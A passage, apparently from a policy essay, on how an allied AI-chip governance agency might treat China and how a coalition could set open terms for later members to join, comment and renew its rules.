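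China is the most important case. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, and he doesn't want the allies to comply with safeguards that others ignore. But he points out that his agreement would offer China a way to regain access by accepting verified limits, which the current controls don't. The American government would object, with reason, that China could use the chips for its military whatever the inspectors found in its commercial laboratories. O'Keefe adds that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the agreement will be seriously weakened unless China is a member. The founders can offer China more for its cooperation while it still needs their chips.

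A coalition could begin with the states that are ready and publish the conditions under which any other state may join. It could let non-members comment on drafts and challenge a refusal before an independent panel. Its first rules could expire after, say, five years unless a majority of the countries that joined later voted to renew them. A reckless state couldn't stop such an agreement from starting, and the founders would have to persuade the later members to keep it.
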